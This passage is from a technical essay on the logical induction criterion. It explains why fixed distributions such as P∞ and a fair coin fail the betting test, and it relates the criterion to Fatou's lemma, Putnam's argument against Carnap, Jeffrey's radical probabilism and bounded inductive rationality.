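The values in the last column keep rising. In a world where the first five tosses are heads and the sixth is tails, only five shares pay out, and the net worth settles at $4. The net worth tends to infinity in only one world, but one is enough to meet the condition.

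For other distributions, the trader has to search for a cheap chain. With the earlier coin that may have two heads, for example, no conjunction of heads ever costs less than 50 cents. In Eisenstat's construction, the trader draws each φₙ from a list of all sentences. When it notices that a conjunction is too expensive, it replaces φₙ and sells its conjunctions from the nth onward, getting its money back because the prices are fixed. By testing the prices more and more sharply, it should settle on a suitable chain. Eisenstat offers this as a sketch and does not work out how to make the orders depend continuously on the prices, but expects that step to be routine.

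It is routine, at least on the tree of coin tosses. We start with one share's worth of holdings at the top of the tree and let the trader divide it at every branch. Suppose that continuing a string with heads costs h and continuing it with tails costs t. On day n the trader passes the fraction

min(1, n × max(0, h − t))

to the tails side and the rest to the heads side. If heads costs no more than tails, tails gets nothing. If heads costs 1 cent more, tails gets half on day 50 and everything from day 100 on. The product of the fractions along the way to a string is the number of shares of it that the trader wants to hold that day, and it buys or sells the difference from the day before. It considers only strings of length m with 2ᵐ ≤ n, so it handles fewer than 2n strings on day n. The formula is continuous and uses only permitted operations.

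This trader never has more than $2 at stake. It passes part of its holdings to heads only if h is less than t + 1/n, so each step along a path it holds roughly halves the price. A string of length m that it holds costs less than 2⁻ᵐ + 1/n, which is at most 2 × 2⁻ᵐ. The holdings at each level add up to one share, so the levels together cost less than

2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

dollars. Since prices never change, rearranging the shares costs nothing.

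One path always takes the cheaper side, or heads if the two cost the same. Each fraction on this path eventually reaches 1 and stays there. The trader therefore owns a whole share of each of the first ten strings on the path from some day on, and of each of the first hundred from some later day on. If the tosses follow this path, then for every m, the trader's net worth is at least m − 2 dollars from some day on. For the coin that may have two heads, the path begins with tails, since tails costs 25 cents and heads 75, and continues with heads forever.

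So every fixed distribution whose prices add up on the tree fails the lasting-gains condition. A fixed distribution whose prices don't add up also fails, because a trader can repeat a Dutch book against it and keep the profits in every plausible world.

### Both conditions together

The fair coin fails under either condition alone but passes if a trader has to meet both. If a trader exploits a fixed distribution Q only when its net worth tends to infinity on a set of worlds to which Q gives positive probability, then every coherent Q passes, whatever the theory. Neither the post nor Eisenstat's reply gives this argument, but it is a short application of *Fatou's lemma*, a standard result about averages of nonnegative quantities.

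Let Xₙ be the trader's net worth on day n, which depends on the world, and suppose that the trader never loses more than b dollars. Write E for the average over worlds, weighted by Q. Since Xₙ always averages zero, Xₙ + b has an average of b on every day, and it is never negative. Fatou's lemma says that the average of the lower limit is at most the lower limit of the averages:

E[lim inf (Xₙ + b)] ≤ lim inf E[Xₙ + b] = b.

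If Xₙ tended to infinity on a set of positive probability, the left side would be infinite.

For example, suppose the trader never loses more than $5, and its net worth tends to infinity in worlds with a total probability of 1%. In each of these worlds, the net worth eventually stays above $1,000. After enough days, it is above $1,000 in worlds with a total probability of at least 0.5%. These worlds alone contribute at least 0.005 × $1,005 = $5.025 to the average of net worth plus $5. The other worlds can't contribute a negative amount, so the average is more than $5, which contradicts the requirement that it equal $5.

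The buy-and-resell trader avoids this contradiction because its peaks on different strings never coincide.

A stronger theorem covers games in which somebody announces the outcome of every bet. According to *Convergence of random series and the rate of convergence* (2011), the capital of a gambler who may not go into debt converges with probability one. That rules out unlimited peaks as well as lasting gains. But nobody announces the tosses in the tree, and the buy-and-resell trader's net worth plus $1 keeps jumping between zero and ever higher peaks. Fatou's lemma still applies because it uses only the average on each day, regardless of what the trader has learned.

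The drawback of this repair is that it drops the ban on underpricing entirely. The proof uses neither the traders' time limits nor the continuity of their orders, and it allows prices of zero. The table that assigns probability 1 to the inconsistency of PA therefore passes again. For fixed distributions over PA, the combined test requires only coherence.

Measuring the worlds by some other distribution μ rules out some constant distributions again. A coherent Q still passes if it gives positive probability to every set of worlds that has positive probability under μ. But if μ gives "PA is consistent" a positive probability, a constant distribution that gives that sentence probability 0 fails.

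One candidate for μ is P∞, which passes its own test. The fair coin fails this test because P∞ gives a positive probability to the world in which every toss is heads, and in that world Eisenstat's trader keeps its gains. More generally, uniform non-dogmatism becomes a requirement again. A fixed distribution that violates it loses to a trader that buys and keeps the low-priced sentences, because P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them being true. This choice of μ seems closest to what Diffractor wanted, although it defines a reasonable fixed distribution by reference to a logical inductor.

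The combined test is also easier to pass for a Bayesian reasoner who conditions a prior on each day's theorems. Suppose the prior gives all the theorems together a probability q above zero. Each new theorem rules out some worlds, but since Xₙ + b is not negative in any world, removing them can't increase its total. The remaining worlds always have a weight of at least q, so the average over them never exceeds b/q, which is $500 if b = $5 and q = 1%. Fatou's lemma again rules out lasting gains on a set of positive probability. A reasoner can therefore pass by taking P∞ for pure logic and conditioning it on PA's theorems. It passes even if the process that publishes the theorems pauses regularly, which would make it fail the original criterion.

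### A criterion for every deductive process

Abram Demski has described another relaxation, *weak logical induction*, in online comments, and credits Eisenstat with most of the work on the proof. The idea is that a trader should have to actually make money, and that a high net worth on one day in some unlikely world should not be enough. Some fixed distributions, including P∞, meet this weaker criterion. The comments describe unpublished work from memory and don't give an exact definition. When somebody later asked whether a write-up existed, the answer was "not yet".

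The theorem Demski recalls is about rules that turn whatever a deductive process has published so far into a price list. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is such a rule, since it works with any process. According to the theorem, a rule that meets the weak criterion for every deductive process also meets the original criterion for every process. Demski adds that the proof may need further technical assumptions. If the theorem is right, the weaker criterion only adds rules that are tailored to a particular process, and Demski regards such tailoring as foreknowledge rather than induction.

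This demand for *universality* excludes fixed distributions. PA has no axioms about the first toss, so adding either b₁ or "not b₁" as an axiom gives a theory that is consistent if PA is. A fixed distribution has a single price for b₁, but that price would have to be $1 under a process for the first theory and $0 under a process for the second. A trader can exploit any other price once the process has published the axiom, and the gains last in every plausible world, so they count under any of the proposals.

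Conditioning the fair coin on what the process publishes avoids this problem, because the price of b₁ then moves to $1 or $0 as required. But a trader can still exploit the reasoner if the process reveals one toss every second day and every toss is heads. The reasoner keeps pricing the next toss at 50 cents, so the trader can buy a share of it, wait a day or two, collect a dollar, and repeat.

A prior might instead raise the probability of heads after each head. If it priced the nth toss at 1 − 1/n dollars, the trader would earn only 1/n dollars a round, but 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … still grows without limit. The total stays finite only if the prior gives a positive probability to an endless run of heads. The same holds for any other sequence of tosses that a program can generate, since some process reveals it. Under a process that never settles the tosses, a price near zero for a long run of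 heads does no harm unless we count gains on paper. But if the rule has to work under every process, it has to work under one that settles the tosses and lets the trader collect those gains. This is presumably how a criterion can rule out underpricing without explicitly banning it.

It is less clear how far the equivalence extends. According to another online description of the same work, the weak and original criteria are equivalent for every market that a program can compute, though a footnote says this is only roughly right. The claim is false if "making money" means that net worth tends to infinity. Suppose a process publishes only on odd days, and a market runs a logical inductor but posts each price list for two days. A program can compute this market, but the market fails the original criterion. Because nothing new appears between the two days, we can merge a trader's orders on those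 days into a single order against the underlying inductor. If the trader's net worth tended to infinity in some world, the merged trader would exploit the inductor, which is impossible. The market therefore meets the lasting-gains condition.

Requiring universality does not rule out this example, because a rule can repeat the previous day's prices on every even day when nothing new has appeared, whatever the process. The underlying inductor must then also withstand traders who know which days those are, and the usual construction can include such traders. The theorem that Demski recalls must therefore either count some traders that the lasting-gains condition excludes or depend on an assumption not stated in the comments.

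## What the cases share and what they mean for reasoners with limited time

Most of the candidates fail the betting test, but for different reasons. All rows concern PA except those for the coin tosses alone and for Presburger arithmetic.

| Candidate | Computable | Coherent | Right on decidable sentences | Prices change | Trade that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents for every undecidable sentence | no | no | yes | never | sell all four combinations of two tosses |
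| 10 cents for each late digit of π being a 7 | yes | no | no | never | wait for the answer, then bet on it |
| Any other fixed table that a program computes | yes | no | no | never | bet on χ, which refers to its own price |
| The truth about all of arithmetic | no | yes | yes | never | take free shares of "PA is inconsistent" |
| Fair coin, tosses alone | yes | yes | yes | never | buy and resell |
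| Limit distribution P∞ | no | yes | yes | never | buy and resell |
| Logical inductor frozen on day N | yes | no | no | until day N | bet on a sentence it has wrong |
| Logical inductor that keeps each list for two days | yes | in the limit | in the limit | every second day | buy and resell, or sell and keep |
| Fixed prior, conditioned on theorems that arrive with regular pauses | varies | varies | varies | only after new theorems | buy and resell, or sell and keep |
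| Garrabrant's average of two logical inductors | yes | in the limit | in the limit | daily | read the answer from the price |
| The truth about Presburger arithmetic, fast process | yes | yes | yes | never | none |
| Logical inductor | yes | in the limit | in the limit | daily | none |

The 10-cent table, the other computable tables and the frozen inductor fail for lack of knowledge. Each misprices a sentence that PA proves or refutes, so a reasoner who trades at its prices loses real money.

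The 50-cent rule fails because its prices don't add up as probabilities must. The table of arithmetical truths is right about every arithmetical statement, but it assigns probability zero to a statement that PA can't disprove.

The fair coin fails because its probabilities never change, and also because the probability it gives to "the first n tosses are all heads" falls to zero as n grows. Uniform non-dogmatism forbids this in the limit of a logical inductor. A market whose prices changed every day but converged to the fair coin's probabilities would therefore fail too.

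P∞ does not have this fault, since a logical inductor converges to it. The market that keeps each list for two days also converges to the limit of its underlying inductor. Both fail only because their probabilities stop changing, permanently for P∞ and for a day at a time for the market. P∞ for pure logic fails for the same reason when a reasoner conditions it on theorems that arrive with regular pauses.

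The average of logical inductors in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* changes daily but is still not a logical inductor, because its prices reveal answers that efficient traders could not have computed in time.

### Is the criterion too strong?

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* concludes from the failure of P∞ that the criterion is too strong, because it restricts how prices approach their limit rather than the limit itself. Suppose we replace a logical inductor's prices with P∞ on every day. On decidable sentences, the new prices are exactly right from the first day, while many of the old ones were wrong for a long time. Yet the market met the criterion only before the replacement, and it seems odd for a standard of good reasoning to favor the less accurate prices.

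The buy-and-resell trader only reads the posted prices, so the usual excuse, that the bookie knew something the reasoner didn't, doesn't apply. But the trader's gains exist only on paper, so the guaranteed loss that the old argument against incoherent prices relied on is missing. This supports the post's complaint about P∞, but it doesn't defend the computable tables, which do lose money.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the result than the post did. In June 2021, one commenter called it pretty troubling for the criterion and asked whether anyone had come to understand it better since. Another found it about as troubling as a diagonal argument, which uses a system's own outputs to construct a case where it fails. In August 2026, a commenter in a discussion about betting and memory loss cited the result as the reason for abandoning logical induction. The commenter also mentioned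 other lines of thought abandoned over a single deep problem, and wondered whether that habit sometimes works badly.

Abandoning the whole theory seems excessive. A criterion that is too strong excludes some reasoners that deserve to pass, but everything proved about those that do pass remains true. Logical inductors still converge, learn patterns ahead of the proofs, and assign pseudorandom sentences probabilities that match how often such sentences are true. Excluding P∞ matters little in practice, because nobody can run it. Excluding the two-day market is more awkward, because a program can run it and it learns nearly as much as the inductor it copies.

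### Trusting later beliefs

In reply to the 2021 comment, Demski called the result puzzling but far from damning. He guessed that it bothers people because they expect revisions to lead toward a state of maximal knowledge. He pointed out that logical inductors fit this idea in another way, because they come to trust their later opinions more than their present ones.

A market can price sentences about its own later prices because those sentences can be written in arithmetic. Suppose a trader buys a tenth of a share of each of ten sentences: "the price of φ on day 1,000 is above 0 cents", "above 10 cents", and so on up to "above 90 cents". If the later price is 30 cents, three of the sentences are true and the bundle pays 30 cents. The bundle's price today is therefore roughly the market's current estimate of the later price. Using more sentences, with smaller steps between them, makes the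 estimate finer.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n gets arbitrarily close to its expectation, on day n, of that sentence's price on a later day f(n), provided a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Suppose the market kept selling such sentences at 50 cents while its expectation of their later price was 60 cents. A trader could buy a share for 50 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a bundle of shares that pays about the later price. On the later day, the trader would sell its share for about what it owed on the bundle, so it would keep about 10 cents each time, whether the price had risen or fallen.

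The self-trust theorem also shows that, in today's market, later prices count as evidence about what is true. Roughly, today's probability for φ, conditional on its later price being above 80 cents, is at least about 80%.

This answers only part of the objection. The theorems measure price differences in cents, and a sentence deep in the tree of coin tosses costs almost nothing both today and later. Its price can therefore halve without contradicting either theorem. But the buy-and-resell trader holds a dollar's worth of the sentence and loses 50 cents, so we can infer little from self-trust about the revisions that defeat this trader.

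The theorems also apply to later days rather than to the limit, which is what fails the test. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) posed the limit case as an open question: is there a logical inductor over PA for which PA proves that every price has a limit, and whose daily prices approach the limit prices it expects?

One simple way to let PA prove that the limits exist is to add a clause to the usual algorithm that sets all prices to zero forever if the deductive process ever contradicts itself. PA is consistent, so the clause never takes effect. But PA can now prove that the limits exist, because they exist if PA is consistent and are all zero if it is not. The price of a tautology such as "φ or not φ" still approaches $1. However, the market expects the limit of that price to be $1 if PA is consistent and zero otherwise, so its overall expectation approaches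 its limit probability that PA is consistent. If that probability is 70%, the market eventually prices the tautology at nearly $1 while its expectation of the limiting price is about 70 cents.

A reply to Garrabrant proposed switching to an arbitrary consistent theory after a contradiction, instead of setting prices to zero. Its author later found a false step in the proof and suspected the construction was broken. A logical inductor defers to its own beliefs on any later day it can compute, but that does not show that it defers to P∞.

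### Putnam's argument and the reason for change

The prices of the coin tosses have to be revised repeatedly, and an older argument by Hilary Putnam gives a reason for most of these seemingly pointless revisions.

In an essay published in 1963, Putnam criticized the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define a fixed measure of how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam required that a program can compute the measure, and that the measure assigns high probability to the correct continuation of any pattern a program can generate, given enough of the pattern. No fixed measure has both properties. The proof for coin tosses constructs a sequence one toss at a time. It computes the measure's probability of heads given the tosses so far, then makes the next toss tails if that probability is above 50% and heads otherwise. Because the measure is computable, a program can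 generate this sequence, yet the measure never gives the actual next toss a probability above 50%, however many tosses came before.

The buy-and-resell trader reaches its highest peaks on the same kind of path, which always takes the cheaper continuation. Putnam's argument works only for a computable measure, because otherwise there might be no program that generates the path. The betting test counts every path, so P∞ fails it too, although by Putnam's standard P∞ is an excellent predictor whose only fault is that it can't be computed.

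A logical inductor's prices on the coin tosses can never all stop changing. By uniform non-dogmatism, their limit must give a positive probability to every path that a program can generate. Given any computable table of probabilities, Putnam's construction generates a path whose probability under that table falls to zero, so no computable table can be the limit. If the prices all stopped changing, they would form such a table, so they can only keep approaching the limit. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, new traders join every day, and some of them bet on patterns in the tosses that no earlier trader bet on. There are always more such patterns, so the prices can keep changing even though no theorem bears on the tosses.

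That reason does not apply to every revision the criterion requires. The two-day market takes into account the same patterns as the inductor behind it and approaches the same limit, but it fails the criterion because its pauses are predictable. P∞ has no patterns left to take into account. In both cases, further change would seem to accomplish nothing except making a trader lose on its resales.

The result gives similarly limited support to the idea that rational belief is a process and not a state. Garrabrant and colleagues write that a good method for refining beliefs about logic can never be entirely finished, since a reasoner can always learn more by thinking longer. The sentence χ is enough to show that this is right for a program that reasons about PA. But a reasoner with the correct table for Presburger arithmetic, or with a coherent price for a single coin, can keep the same beliefs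 forever. The criterion also applies only to infinite sequences of belief states, not to individual states.

### Changing one's mind without new evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view fits this pattern unusually well. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, he denied that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point. He also denied that only a newly learned certainty can justify a change of belief.

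In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose that the glimpse raises their probability that the cloth is green from 30% to 70%. They have not learned any statement for certain, so they have nothing to condition on. Suppose they also think that a green cloth has a 40% chance of selling tomorrow and any other colour an 80% chance. If the glimpse leaves those two figures alone, the probability of a sale falls from

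0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 68%

to

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 52%.

The requirement that the two figures stay the same is called *rigidity*. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the glimpse raises the probability of green to 100%.

A logical inductor revises its toss prices even on days when the deductive process outputs nothing, whereas the person with the cloth at least had a glimpse to respond to. Jeffrey permits changes without new certainties, and the criterion requires them.

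Radical probabilism alone doesn't promise good results, however. It allows more ways of changing one's mind than strict conditioning does, and a more permissive rule can't guarantee convergence or calibration if the stricter rule doesn't. For logical inductors, these guarantees come from the betting test. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that someone who regards probabilities as subjective can still consistently call some judgments better than others. Logical induction gives one example, because two inductors may disagree forever about an undecidable sentence while both avoid every error that an efficient trader could exploit.

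Disagreement is harder to sustain when outcomes are revealed. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, considers two forecasters who repeatedly issue probabilities for the whole infinite future. Either the outcomes discredit at least one of them, or their forecasts converge. Vovk strengthens this theorem along the lines of Jeffrey's view. The tosses in the tree are never revealed, so nothing comparable forces two logical inductors to agree on them.

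### Judging a reasoner by its rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge an agent only on the rewards it receives, so gains on paper don't count. In each round the agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given. The agent is tested against *hypotheses*, which are programs that output a recommended option in each round and a promised reward for taking it.

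The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. This means that the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

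Suppose that in round t the agent can take either the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is worth 0 or 1, or a guaranteed payment x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. The reward always matches that promise, so from some round on the agent's estimate of its reward must be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, they are worth 0.5 on average, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent has to earn about the larger of 0.5 and x. To do that, it must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

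A bet on a toss that nobody reveals pays no reward, so the buy-and-resell trader has no counterpart in this theory. An unchanging agent can still fail, even if its estimates are always correct. Suppose that the two options in every round are labelled "1/3" and "2/3" and pay those amounts, and that an agent always takes 2/3 and estimates 2/3. A hypothesis that always recommends 1/3 and promises a reward of 1 promises more than the agent estimates in every round. The agent never tests this hypothesis, so it violates the second condition.

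To pass, the agent must take the worse option infinitely often, so this theory also rules out an agent that takes the better option in every round. The agent can take the worse option in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By round 1,024 it has lost 10/3 in total over these ten tests, or about 0.003 a round, and the average loss keeps shrinking. The purpose of the extra activity is easier to see in this case, though, because the agent has to treat all hypotheses by one general rule, and in most problems it can't know that a promise is false without testing it.

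Like a logical inductor, such an agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If a hypothesis had time to work out the agent's choice, it could always recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agent needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow as slowly as desired. Their construction holds an auction in each round, and hypotheses that break their promises run out of money to bid. The theory covers beliefs less fully than logical induction does, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version would also make the agent's beliefs coherent.

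### A reasoner that has to stop

The logical induction criterion gives almost no guidance to a reasoner with a deadline. It puts no limit on how long prices may stay bad, so the failure of a market whose prices stop changing gives no reason to stop on one day rather than another. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this as a gap in the theory, which doesn't yet estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

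Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that anyone can fill the gap completely. They say that no theory can explain how best to use ten hours on a particular computer for every possible problem, or what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. Their own agents learn to bet well on remote digits of π only after many rounds.

The different kinds of failure still matter to a reasoner that stops updating its prices. Suppose it keeps accepting bets at those prices for another 1,000 days. If it prices the coin tosses like a fair coin, the buy-and-resell trader is at one point $511 ahead on paper but never collects any of it. If the reasoner also prices a theorem at 10 cents, and a proof is already available, a trader that buys one share a day collects $900 from it. A reasoner with a finite future can therefore leave its prices for the tosses unchanged without harm, but it can lose money if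 it keeps taking bets on questions that other people can still answer.

A different approach is to look for the program that would do best on a given machine, taking into account the time and effort it spends thinking. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Russell and Subramanian, develops this idea under the name *bounded optimality*. It builds on Good's 1971 distinction between perfect rationality and rationality that allows for the time and effort of deliberation. A program that stops at the right moment can be optimal in this sense even if its beliefs would look badly wrong after another year of thought.

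Russell and Subramanian also suspected, but did not prove, that simple designs which would reach the right decision given enough time may be poor starting points for agents that must act quickly. If they are right, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues may be a poor model for practical reasoners, whatever one thinks of P∞. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that bounded optimality moves the problem from the agent to the designer, who has to find the best program, and that is hard in general.
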